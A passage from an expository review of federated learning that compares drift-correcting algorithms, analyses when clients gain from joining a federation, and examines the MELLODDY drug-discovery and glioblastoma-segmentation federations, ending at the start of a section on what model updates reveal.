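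Newer comparisons disagree about the ranking. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark on medical data, tested six algorithms in 16 settings. FedProx was best in seven, mostly on non-IID data. FedAvg and SCAFFOLD did best on IID data, which is surprising for SCAFFOLD because it was designed to correct drift. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) compares algorithms for training language models that process text with a running memory, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. FedProx had the lowest average perplexity in 34 of 36 comparisons. SCAFFOLD ranked eighth, slightly behind FedAvg, when the clients' text came from similar domains. At the highest skew, it ranked third and had 18% lower perplexity than FedAvg. Its lead over FedAvg also grew with the number of local steps, from 4.5% at 64 steps to 10% at 256. Drift should be worst with high skew and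 many local steps, so these results fit the theory better than most.

Three other papers compare SCAFFOLD with FedAvg while proposing a method of their own:

- *FedVG* (2026) reports accuracy on COVID-19 images with strong label skew (α = 0.1): 87.5% for FedAvg, 88.0% for FedProx and 68.3% for SCAFFOLD. On skin images at even stronger skew (α = 0.05), SCAFFOLD led FedAvg by 75.4% to 73.5%.
- *FedOAED* (2025) reports that SCAFFOLD stalled near 20% accuracy on Shakespeare when few clients took part in each round, while FedAvg held up unexpectedly well.
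- *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) found the opposite on CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network. SCAFFOLD did best, about 7.5 points ahead of the paper's own method, which in turn beat FedAvg. SCAFFOLD followed a different training schedule there, so the methods did not get equal amounts of computation.

The evidence supports FedProx as a low-overhead default on skewed data but gives no reason to expect a large gain from it. SCAFFOLD is riskier because it can do much worse than FedAvg, though it can help a lot when a few institutions take part in every round and train locally for a long time.

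### Sharp losses and noisy gradients

Linear classifiers gained more from SCAFFOLD than deep networks did. Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*. A control variate from the last round is useful only if the gradient has changed little since. The sharpness of the loss is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. SCAFFOLD's guarantee requires sharpness to stay below the order of 1/(η · s), a limit that falls as clients take more local steps.

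In deep networks, sharpness tends to rise during training until it levels off. Khandelwal and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 halved that level, while the number of local steps had almost no effect on it. Clients that take many steps therefore break the condition, and lowering the learning rate does not help because the sharpness rises to match. As sharpness increased, SCAFFOLD estimated the shared gradient less accurately, while FedAvg's error stayed about the same. The experiments used small networks, eight clients, 5,000 images and full gradients. They show a correlation between sharpness and SCAFFOLD's error, but do not test whether SCAFFOLD would outperform FedAvg in a large network if its sharpness were kept low.

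Small batches cause a separate problem because they make gradients noisy. In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) proved that, for strongly convex losses with every client taking part, SCAFFOLD removes the bias due to client differences but keeps a smaller one due to noise. If a loss rises more steeply to the right of its minimum than to the left, noise that pushes the weight right meets a stronger correction than noise that pushes it left, so the weight's average is slightly left of the minimum. The leading part of this bias is proportional to the step size and to the gradient noise, and it shrinks as the number of clients grows, but smaller terms remain. The bias would be zero in the two-client example, because both losses are symmetric.

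Their main result is more encouraging. Up to some number of clients, doubling the clients halves the number of gradients that each must compute to reach a given precision. On synthetic regression problems with 10 to 10,000 clients, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg every time. Its error kept falling with more clients in linear regression, but in logistic regression 10,000 clients did no better than 1,000. Where adding clients helps, they reach one shared answer faster, which requires only that their noise is independent, not that they are diverse.

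### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these studies start from random weights, but a developer today can usually start from a pretrained network. In *Where to Begin?* (2022), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues at Meta ran 15 combinations of client and server methods from both starting points, on two image datasets and two text datasets. Three of the four datasets had natural divisions between users.

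Pretraining raised accuracy by up to 40% and narrowed the gaps between IID and non-IID data and between training methods. When training started from random weights, methods designed for client differences usually helped. When it started from pretrained weights, using Adam on the server mattered more than any of the drift corrections that Nguyen, Wang and colleagues tried. These included FedProx, FedNova and MimeLite, in which clients use the server's momentum, but not SCAFFOLD. With pretrained weights, clients could also train longer between rounds without lowering the final accuracy.

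Nguyen, Wang and colleagues looked at the clients' updates to find out why. From random weights, the updates of different clients were nearly at right angles, so averaging them partly wasted the clients' work. From pretrained weights, they pointed in more similar directions. The loss was also less sharp at the start, with a sharpness of 662 for pretrained weights and 4,843 for random ones on CIFAR-10, and 26 and 356 on handwritten characters. If Khandelwal and colleagues are right about sharpness, a pretrained start should also make control variates more accurate, but neither group tested that.

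This weakens the case for elaborate corrections when a federation fine-tunes an existing model. It also means that much of the agreement between clients comes from the public data used to pretrain the model.

### An optimum that suits neither client

All these methods are meant to find the weights that minimise the shared loss f(w). In theory, SCAFFOLD reaches them for convex losses, apart from a small bias due to noise, and the other corrections get closer to them or get there faster. These methods fix a fault in the training procedure, but they don't address whether a single set of weights is what each client needs.

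The two-client example shows how far apart these questions can be.

| | Shared weight | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, five local steps | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.214 |
| SCAFFOLD, or pooled training | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.200 |
| Client 1 alone | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| Client 2 alone | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

Replacing FedAvg with SCAFFOLD lowers the shared loss and client 2's loss, but it raises client 1's loss from 0.24 to 0.32 because the drift had favoured client 1. Both clients still do worse on their own data than they would by training alone. A better optimizer can't change that, because the shared model is a single number and the clients' optima are 0 and 1.

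## Participants who do better training alone

In the two-client example, both clients would have done better on their own data without the federation, but an invented example can't show how often this happens in practice. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) measured this by comparing the shared model with each participant's local model on that participant's own data. Most earlier studies had reported accuracy only on a test set drawn from all participants, and that accuracy can be high even when many participants would do better with their local models.

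### Reddit users whose own models won

Yu and colleagues used one month of Reddit posts from 80,000 users with 150 to 500 posts each. FedAvg trained a next-word model with ten million weights for 5,000 rounds, with 100 users per round. Each user also trained a local model from scratch. The newest tenth of each user's posts served as test data. For a second task, the researchers divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 participants with mild label skew (α = 0.9).

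They repeated both tasks with two protections that a real federation might want. With differential privacy, the server caps the size of each update and adds random noise, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person. With median aggregation, a defence against malicious participants, the server updates each weight by the median of the returned changes instead of the mean. The table shows how many participants had a local model that beat the shared one.

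| How the server combined updates | Next word, 80,000 users | Photographs, 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.2% | 1% |
| Averaging with differential privacy | 21.2% | 11% |
| Median | 52.2% | 34% |

With plain averaging, about nine users in ten gained from the federation. Both protections left more participants worse off because they limit the effect of unusual updates, which unusual participants need most. Suppose that 3 of the 100 users in a round share a slang word. Each of them returns a change of +1 in a weight tied to that word, and the other 97 return 0. The mean change is 0.03, so the model gradually learns the word with plain averaging. With the median, the change is 0 in every such round and the model does not learn it.

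The 7,377 users who did better alone than under plain averaging tended to write few, simple words in sentences unlike other people's, such as "gucci gang gucci gang gucci gang", a repetition that a local model learns easily. When Yu and colleagues retrained the shared model without these users, its mean accuracy was 20.01%, against 20.02% before. One of the four tests for a federation is whether differences among the members help the group, and these users' differences helped the others very little. These users also lost little by leaving, since the new model predicted 20.1% of their words correctly without their contribution, compared with 20.3% for the original.

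These counts are rough. A tenth of 150 to 500 posts is only 15 to 50, so the outcomes of some close comparisons must be due to chance.

### How much data makes a partner unnecessary

Estimating an average is the simplest problem in which a client can do worse by joining. Suppose each of M clients wants to know one number, such as the average recovery time of its own patients. The true averages differ between clients with variance v. Each client has n measurements with noise variance s². A client that works alone averages its own measurements and has an expected squared error of s²/n.

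If all clients average their estimates, the noise falls to s²/(Mn), because Mn measurements now go into the result. But the result estimates the average of all the clients' true values, while client j wants its own. Client j's value has weight 1/M in that average, and so does each of the other M − 1 values. The expected squared gap between the average and client j's value is therefore

v · [(1 − 1/M)² + (M − 1)/M²] = v · (M − 1)/M

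and the total error of the shared estimate is

s²/(Mn) + v · (M − 1)/M

Joining pays if this is less than s²/n. Subtracting s²/(Mn) from both sides leaves v · (M − 1)/M on the left and (s²/n) · (M − 1)/M on the right. The factor (M − 1)/M cancels, so the condition is

n < s²/v

The threshold does not depend on the number of partners. With s² = 100 and v = 4, it is 25 measurements per client.

| Measurements per client | Error alone | Error shared by 10 clients | Error shared by 1,000 clients |
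|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

A client with 100 measurements does worse with 1,000 partners than with ten, because its own data make up a smaller share of the average.

The Reddit users who did better training alone did not have unusually large amounts of text. Someone who keeps repeating a phrase is easy to predict from a few examples, so s² is small and the threshold is low. These users' sentences were also very different from everyone else's. The error in the formula is an average over clients, so a client with an unusual true value does worse than the table shows.

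### Which federations hold together

In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derived these errors exactly for averages and linear regression, and used them to work out which federations would survive if members could leave. They treat the clients as players in a hedonic game, in which players care only about who is in their own group. A division into groups is core-stable if no set of players could form a new group that all of them would prefer.

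When all clients have the same amount of data and that amount is below s²/v, the only core-stable outcome is one federation of everybody. Above that threshold, everyone trains alone. Clients with different amounts of data can prefer different partners. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, s² is 10 and v is 1. Clients A and B have 5 measurements each, client C has 25, and the shared estimate weights clients by how much data they have.

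| Who federates | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would do best with exactly one small partner. But A and B both do best with each other, because C's data would dominate any average that included it. The only stable outcome is for A and B to federate while C trains alone. The participant with the most data may therefore not want to join a federation, or the others may not want it to join.

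Donahue and Kleinberg also let each client mix the shared estimate with its own. With the best mix, a client always does better by joining than by working alone, however much data it has. But a smaller group of clients can still do better without the others. For example, three clients with 30 measurements each have an error of 0.278 when they train together, and 0.280 if a client with 300 measurements joins them.

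This problem disappears if each client can weight every other client's estimate separately, because a client can give an unhelpful partner zero weight. Every client then does best in the full federation, and the three small clients' error falls to 0.269. However, clients have to see one another's individual models, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent by revealing only the sum of the updates.

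The theory assumes that clients know the best weights, and it covers only averages and linear regression. Clients can share part of what a neural network learns and keep the rest separate, which they can't do when the model is a single number.

### Three forms of personalization

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to adapt a shared model. The client takes the finished model and trains it further on its own data. Estimating an average shows why it matters when the client stops. If a client starts from the shared average and takes gradient steps of size 0.1 towards its own estimate, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The best place to stop is a fraction

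v / (v + s²/n)

of the way, which is the share of the spread between clients' estimates that comes from real differences and not from noise. In the ten-client federation, a client with ten measurements should go 29% of the way, or about three steps, and its error falls to 3.6. A client with 100 measurements should go 80% of the way, or about fifteen steps, and its error falls to 0.8. Both do better than they would with either the shared estimate or their own. A client that never stops ends up at its own estimate, with no benefit from having joined.

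Yu and colleagues tested four ways of adapting the Reddit and photograph models:

- retraining all the weights
- retraining only the top layer
- retraining with a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to the shared task
- retraining with a penalty for giving outputs that differ from the shared model's

After plain averaging, the simple method of retraining only the top layer worked best. Adaptation cut the share of Reddit users whose local model did better from 9.2% to 0.04%. The share fell from 21.2% to 1.9% with differential privacy, and from 52.2% to 18.7% with median aggregation. On the photographs, no local model beat the adapted model. Yu and colleagues plot the best of the four results for each participant, so these counts overstate the benefit of adaptation if they used the test data to pick it.

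Yu and colleagues conclude that adaptation makes up for the accuracy lost to the protections, but their averages support this in only one of four cases. On word prediction, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the median lowered it by 2.8, while adaptation added 2.1 points in both cases. On the photographs, adaptation added 6.8 points against a loss of 7.8 from differential privacy, and 6.3 against a loss of 11.9 from the median. They suspect that the median excludes some users so completely that the shared model is a poor starting point for them.

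Another form of personalization shares only part of the network. The lower layers of a neural network, called the body, turn an input into a list of features, and the output layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. Clients can train the body together while each keeps a private head. Two clients that disagree about the right answer to the same input can then share features but answer differently. They can even have different prediction tasks, because their outputs don't need to have the same meaning.

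Clustering sorts clients into groups and trains one model for each group. Suppose five of ten clients have a true average of 8 and the other five have 12, with 100 measurements each and s² = 100 as before. A client that trains alone has an error of 1. A single average over all ten clients is near 10 and has an error of 4.1. Averaging within the right group reduces the error to 0.2.

However, someone has to work out which clients belong in which group. With 100 measurements, a client's own estimate is typically off by 1, so it is easy to tell the clients near 8 from those near 12. With ten measurements, it is typically off by about 3, which makes the groups hard to tell apart, and clients with so little data are the ones that most need partners.

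Jung replaces fixed groups with a network that links clients with similar data. Each client trains its own model and is penalised for differing from its neighbours, more heavily where the link is stronger. Clients train alone if there are no links, and end up with a single shared model if very strong links connect them all.

### Ten drug companies and a shared body

The MELLODDY project tried private heads on an industrial scale. Ten pharmaceutical companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca, used European funding to train a joint model to predict how candidate drug molecules behave in laboratory tests, or assays. The companies treat their results as trade secrets. They also run their assays under different protocols, so they had few prediction tasks in common.

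*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. For the main tasks, the companies used about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 assays on about 20 million compounds. They used another two billion measurements, mostly from cruder screening tests, only as extra training data.

The input to the model is a molecule's fingerprint, x, which encodes the chemical structures it contains. In the simplest version, one shared layer turns this into features, h = σ(W₀x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Company k's private head, Wₖ, then predicts the results of that company's own assays as Wₖh. Training repeats the following steps for every batch of data:

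1. Each company computes the gradients for the shared weights W₀ and for its own head.
2. It updates its head privately.
3. It sends the server an encrypted gradient for W₀.
4. The server adds up the encrypted gradients and returns the result, which only the companies can decrypt, and they all make the same change to W₀.

This is FedSGD with private heads. The companies never train the shared layer separately, so client drift cannot arise, but they have to communicate after every batch. One pass over the data took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, and computing cost $1.19 million in the project's third year.

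Each company compared the federated model with one of the same basic design trained on its own data.

| Measure | What it captures | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR | How well the model picks out active molecules | 4% |
| R² | How closely predicted values match measured ones | 2% |
| Conformal efficiency | How often the model can give a confident answer about new types of molecule | 10% |

These percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect one. If a company's own model scored 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1, a 4% gain would bring it to 0.616. In their review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026) call the gains modest, which seems fair for a model that learned from ten companies' data instead of one.

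The gains were fairly even. Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten companies improved on all three measures. The main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), by Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, makes the slightly more cautious claim that each company improved on its "classification and/or regression models". *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) reports an interim comparison in which the median gain in conformal efficiency was 5.5% and the largest was 9.7%.

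A company can gain on average without gaining on every assay. The platform included an option called model fusion, which let a company choose the best model for each task from its own models and the federated ones, so it could keep a local model wherever that did better.

MELLODDY has no pooled model for comparison because the companies would not have shared their data. Their separate models could not be combined into an ensemble either, because each predicted the results of different assays. The experiment therefore shows that federated training improved on the companies' local models, but not how much accuracy they lost by keeping their data separate.

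The companies also could not tell whose data had produced the gains. Secure aggregation hides individual contributions, and Oldenhof and colleagues say that the standard method of dividing credit, the Shapley value, is often infeasible to compute. It requires training a model for a huge number of combinations of participants. The server weighted every data point equally, so companies with more data had more influence on the shared layer. Schemes that evened out the companies' influence gave worse results.

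Heyndrickx and colleagues found markedly larger gains on assays that measure how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a drug, and on standard safety tests. More data kept improving predictions, but by less and less.

One explanation, given in Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix*, is that the gains were largest where several companies measured similar things on related molecules, and that the amount of data mattered less. This fits the averaging example, in which partners help more when v is small. The author led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY, but Apheris sells federated networks to drug companies and so has an interest in the argument. The page also describes a 2025 study at the drug company Merck KGaA, in which Schliephacke, Kuhn and Friedrich added another company's public data to their own. On one assay, where the public molecules were new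 to Merck, overconfident predictions halved. Where the molecules largely overlapped with Merck's, the extra data gave no benefit and sometimes made the model's confidence less reliable. The study pooled data and did not use federated learning, but it suggests that a good partner measures the same thing on different molecules.

### Who joins now, and who only takes the model

Drug companies have continued to build federations since MELLODDY. Apheris says that five companies now train a model with a shared body and private heads through its network, and that two more are joining. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, a 2026 feature article, describes a less symmetrical arrangement in which other companies use some of Eli Lilly's models through its TuneLab platform, and in return Lilly trains those models on their data. The article also covers FAITE, a pilot in which five companies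 are testing federated learning for antibodies and other biologic drugs.

Companies with valuable data still have reason to hesitate. BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than big tech infrastructure* (2026) describes the extent of participation as an open question, since other members benefit from whatever a company contributes. Another BioCentury article, *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026), points out that federation can't help when the whole industry has too few observations, as with clinical evidence of whether drugs work. In the averaging formula, s²/(Mn) then stays large even with every client included.

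Hospitals also vary in size, and an average over all patients can hide a small hospital's loss. The supplement to *Personalized Federated Learning for Predicting Disability Progression in Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) addresses this by reporting results for each country and by giving both the usual average, weighted by the amount of data, and one that counts every client equally.

Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and Noor (2025) compared three choices for a hospital: train alone, join the federation, or free-ride by taking the finished model without helping to train it. The best choice depended on how much data the hospital had. The averaging example shows why free-riding can be tempting. Suppose a client and its nine potential partners have ten measurements each, again with s² = 100 and v = 4. The client's error is 10 if it trains alone and 4.6 if it joins. If it stays out and uses the other nine clients'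 average, its error is 5.6, so it gets about four-fifths of the benefit of joining without contributing anything. With 100 measurements each, the free-rider's error is also 4.6, but a client that trains alone has an error of only 1, so it gains nothing from the shared estimate.

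## A brain-tumour model trained across hospitals

A partner's data help most when each client has few examples of its own, as hospitals normally do for a rare disease. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, affects about three people in 100,000, and median survival with standard treatment is 14.6 months. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline these tumours on scans from six continents, in what was then the largest federated study.

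### Three regions of one tumour

Each patient in the study had four MRI scans, which show different tissues clearly. For every cubic millimetre of brain, the model predicts which of three nested regions, if any, it belongs to. The enhancing tumour is the part that brightens after a contrast agent is injected. The tumour core also includes the dead tissue, and is what surgeons aim to remove. The whole tumour also includes the swollen and infiltrated tissue around the core, and matters for radiotherapy.

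The researchers scored outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares the volume P that the model marked with the volume R that experts marked:

Dice = 2 · |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

Here |P ∩ R| is the overlap. If the model marks 100 cubic millimetres, the experts mark 140, and 96 are marked by both, the score is 192/240 = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0.

### From 185 public cases to 49 hospitals

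Pati and colleagues trained in three stages. They trained their public initial model on scans from BraTS, a competition whose organisers publish brain scans with expert labels. They removed all cases from hospitals due to join the federation, which left 231 cases from 16 sites. They used 185 for training and 46 for validation.

A preliminary federation then added 19 hospitals, for a total of 2,471 cases. The public data formed a separate client, so that further training would not erase what the shared model had learned from them. The researchers used this stage to test the process and fix network faults. The final federation had 49 hospitals plus the public data. In each round, every site made one pass over its own scans, and a server at the University of Pennsylvania ran ordinary FedAvg. The researchers saw no meaningful change after round 42 and stopped after round 73.

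The study covered 6,314 patients at 71 sites, but the final model was trained on data from about 4,600 patients at 65 sites. The researchers kept the other six sites, with 590 patients, for testing, and the 65 training sites held back a fifth of their cases for validation.

| Region | Initial model's Dice at participating sites | Final model's gain there | Final model's gain at the six outside sites |
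|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

These gains appear to be relative, which would take the tumour core from 0.62 to about 0.82 and the whole tumour from 0.75 to about 0.87. The abstract gives the whole-tumour gain as 23%, but the results section gives 16%. Pati and colleagues also compared ten candidates for the final model on some of the outside scans, which may have slightly inflated the outside results, though the candidates differed little.

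On a central collection of outside scans, the preliminary model did much better than the initial one. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases as the preliminary one but was not significantly better. Pati and colleagues point out that the preliminary model was already within the range of disagreement between human experts, which left little room to improve.

### A baseline of 185 patients

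Every gain in the table is relative to the public initial model. The gains reflect the benefit of training on about 25 times as much data, and pooling the same scans would have brought that benefit too. They can't show whether federated training matched pooling, because the hospitals would not have released their scans to train a pooled model.

The baseline was also weaker than the best public alternative. The 2021 edition of BraTS had 1,251 labelled training cases. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent 41 models trained on pooled public data to 32 institutions, many of them from the federation. The top-ranked model had a median Dice above 0.9 at most institutions, though it failed badly on some patients. The federated model was not among the 41, so its advantage over a well-made model trained on public data is unknown.

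Pati and colleagues rely on earlier work by some of the same researchers for the claim that federated training matches pooling. *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) used 210 BraTS patients, grouped by the ten institutions that had contributed them, with 4 to 88 patients each. The data were already in one place, so the researchers could train every kind of model. The task was simpler, since the network used one type of scan and outlined only the whole tumour. They tested on more BraTS patients and on patients from two hospitals that had contributed nothing to the training data.

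| Model | BraTS test, 55 patients | Washington University, 18 patients | MD Anderson, 29 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single institution, average of ten | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| Single institution with 88 patients | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| Federated | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Pooled | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 |

The federated model beat the best single institution's model on all three test sets, as expected if a collective outperforms its members. It closed about four-fifths of the gap between that model and the pooled model. The remaining gap, at most 0.011, is close to the variation between repeated runs. Federated training took 2.26 times as many passes over the data as pooled training.

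Each institution gained much less on its own patients, where the federated models scored on average 2.63% higher than the institutions' own models and the pooled models 3.17% higher. A model trained at one hospital suits that hospital's scanners and patients, so joining the federation helps mainly with patients from elsewhere. The averages don't show how evenly the institutions shared the gains. Sheller and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, or a single institution with as many patients as the federation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

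### Four hospitals' separate models did about as well

Pati and colleagues tested an ensemble of models from the four largest sites, each with more than 200 cases. Each site trained the public initial model further on its own scans, and the researchers averaged the four models' predictions. The ensemble drew on about a third of the federation's data. On 154 outside cases, it did not differ significantly from the final federated model in any tumour region, with p-values ranging from 0.06 for the whole tumour to 0.5 for the enhancing tumour.

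The paper concludes that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, but the comparison doesn't test that, because an ensemble of four hospitals is already a collaboration. The relevant comparison is with each large hospital's own model. The lack of a significant difference on 154 cases also doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally good.

Pati and colleagues suggest that the ensemble did well partly because all four models benefited from the varied data of the 16 public sites. The four hospitals were also comprehensive cancer centres with laboratories experienced in this kind of analysis. The federated model is still more practical for a clinic with modest computers, which would run one network instead of four.

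### Agreeing what counts as tumour

The hospitals' scans needed a lot of preparation before they could be used together. The organisers gave every site the same software, which aligned each scan to a standard brain atlas, resampled it to one-millimetre cubes and removed the skull. Removing the skull also prevents anyone from reconstructing a patient's face.

The same software drafted the labels. Three existing networks, trained on BraTS data, each produced an outline, and the software could merge the outlines. Neuroradiology experts at the hospital then corrected the draft by hand, following a written protocol with example pictures and a list of common mistakes. The organisers also held interactive sessions to explain the protocol. In a survey after the study, 96% of the sites called the documentation on preparing data essential.

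This work removed differences that no averaging rule could have handled. Part of the tumour core doesn't brighten with the contrast agent and is hard to tell from swelling. If one hospital labels such tissue as core and another labels it as swelling, similar scans get conflicting labels, which neither a single shared model nor a correction for client drift can reconcile. A common labelling protocol prevents this before training starts, and common processing steps reduce the differences between scanners.

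If experts left some drafts mostly unchanged, the federation was learning partly from models that other people had trained on pooled public data.

### Faulty labels that nobody could inspect centrally

Because scans stay at each hospital in federated learning, an engineer who suspects a bad label can't simply open the scan, as they could if the data were held in one data centre. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, a review, lists this reduced ability to explore and troubleshoot data among the method's drawbacks.

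Pati and colleagues monitored the shared model's validation scores during training, which revealed only faults large enough to lower the overall score. They found subtler faults after training by looking for hospitals where the model scored unusually badly. One was Site 48, which had 46 cases. Unusual patients or a poor model could have explained the low score there, but a small sample that the site shared contained wrong labels.

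Site 48 did little visible harm because its 46 cases, out of about 5,700, gave it less than 1% of the weight in the average. Pati and colleagues say they don't know how much better the model would have been without such data.

Zenk and colleagues later measured how common faulty labels were. After their competition, one of the organisers reviewed the 1,201 test cases that 16 institutions could share. Of these, 125 (10.4%) had major errors, such as empty outlines, duplicate scans or badly aligned images. In 43 cases the expert had marked blood as enhancing tumour. The federation's hospitals had already put their labels through the earlier study's checks.

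Ranking the cases by how well their labels agreed with a leading model's outlines would have narrowed the search for errors. When Zenk and colleagues did this, the fifth with the worst agreement contained 54.4% of the major errors. At that rate, a reviewer who opened about 240 cases would find 68 faulty ones. A hospital could run this check on its own computers. But the check misses errors that the model has also learned to make, which may include marking blood as tumour, since that error also occurs in the public training data.

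A network may not need perfect labels. Pati and colleagues cite a study in which a network learned from 641 glioblastoma cases labelled by trained operators. Twenty neuroradiologists, who did not know which outlines came from the network, rated its outlines higher on average than the operators'. This is plausible when labelling mistakes vary at random, because the network learns what the labels have in common. It is harder for the network to avoid a mistake that a whole hospital makes consistently.

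### Security interviews and weeks of email

The organisers had to negotiate with every hospital to set up the federation. Information security officers interviewed them and reviewed the software, and the open code made the review easier. Ethics boards approved the use of the scans. Each site appointed a technical lead, and the organisers tested its hardware and its connection to the server. They used personal contact to verify who was connecting. Emails and conference calls took up much of their time, and undetected faults sometimes interrupted training. Pati and colleagues call this effort a "huge roadblock" for future studies unless automated tools take over some of it.

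Zenk and colleagues had the same trouble even though their 32 institutions only had to run finished models. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took a manageable 86 hours, but installing the system at every site took several weeks, because the hospitals' computers differed and the organisers had to diagnose faults from log files, emails and video calls. Five institutions ran only some of the models.

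### Coordination or averaging

The result depended on the human work, but it is hard to say how much of the result that work explains. To measure the value of the common protocol, someone would have to train the same federation with each hospital labelling in its own way, and nobody has done this. Several results do suggest that other methods can replace weight averaging once the data are comparable.

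The four-hospital ensemble never averaged any weights. Sheller and colleagues also tested a method without averaging, in which they passed a single model from one institution to the next in repeated cycles. When the institutions picked the best of the resulting models together, it scored 0.855, 0.775 and 0.820 on the three test sets, compared with 0.858, 0.771 and 0.820 for the federated model. The cyclic method's results varied more when the researchers left out one institution at a time, and a similar scheme did worse than averaging in the 2021 round of the competition that Zenk and colleagues describe. So averaging is the steadier method, but most of the improvement over single hospitals came from learning on many hospitals' scans, with or without averaging.

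The competition, the FeTS challenge, keeps everything fixed except the federated method. In 2022, Zenk and colleagues found that many entries improved on plain FedAvg in their own experiments by adjusting each site's influence during training. The highest-ranked entry used only the six largest sites. The ranking rewarded speed as well as accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the small sites had nothing to add.

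Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025), in *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024*, compared six further methods on the same public data, with 1,251 training cases and 570 hidden test cases. All entries used one type of network and had one week of simulated training time. The two most accurate borrowed from PID controllers, which engineers use to keep a machine on target by reacting to the current error, its accumulated history and its rate of change. One of them, FedPID, sets a site's weight from three quantities:

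- the number of cases at the site
- the recent fall in its loss
- the fall in its loss since the first round

Dice scores for the enhancing tumour ranged from 0.620 to 0.733, and scores for the other two regions varied about as much. So the choice of federated method can matter a great deal when the data, labels and network are the same. But the results include neither plain FedAvg nor a pooled model, so they don't show how much the best entries gained over simple averaging. The entries also differed in which sites they selected and how long those sites trained. The contest ran on one machine, which left out lost connections, unequal hardware and the work of coordinating institutions.

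*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026) sets out the rules for a 2027 round and supplies weighted FedAvg and two other averaging rules as reference methods. The number of training cases will vary about a hundredfold across sites.

The hospitals' staff and the organisers divided the work, corrected one another and changed their practice in response, all of which researchers on collective intelligence look for in a group. The server's averaging involved none of this, though the resulting model benefited from the cooperation. If the federation was collectively intelligent in the sense that Woolley and colleagues study in human groups, the strongest evidence is in the meetings and the labelling protocol.

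### Newer guidance and another radiotherapy task

In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) treat the organisational side of federation as central, advising on data governance as well as model performance. They say that federation can make models more accurate by enlarging the sample, but list operational complexity, privacy risks and unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the drawbacks. Demand for such federations may grow, because oncologists increasingly split common cancers into subtypes with few patients each. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which concerns anal cancer, argues that all cancers are becoming rare cancers in this sense.

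In October 2026, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) announced a federation for planning radiotherapy of the head and neck. Doctors need a CT scan to calculate the radiation dose, but MRI shows soft tissue better. The KIT models generate a synthetic CT image from scans that a patient already has. According to idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, this could spare some patients an extra CT scan and its X-rays. The researchers trained the models across clinics without exchanging patient data and present the result as evidence that such training is technically feasible.

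Synthetic CT may need less agreement than the tumour study did. If the model learns by comparing its output with a real CT scan of the same patient, that scan serves as the correct answer and no expert has to draw one. The clinics would still have to align their images and allow for differences between machines.

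## What model updates reveal and what one participant can change

The hospitals in the brain-tumour federation kept their scans and sent only model weights to a server, which averaged all the weights it received. Keeping the scans local protects patients only if the weights reveal nothing about the scans, and averaging protects the model only if it dilutes bad contributions. Researchers have found cases where each assumption fails, but they disagree about how often this happens in practice.

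### Typed words in a keyboard update

In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the next-word model from Google's Gboard app and tested what an update to it reveals. They trained the model on public text messages, as a phone would train it on its owner's messages, and then tried to recover the text from the update. To do this, an observer needs the model's design, the shared weights the phone received and the weights it returned. In plain FedAvg, a server that follows the protocol has all three. Researchers call such a server "honest but curious" if it studies what it receives.

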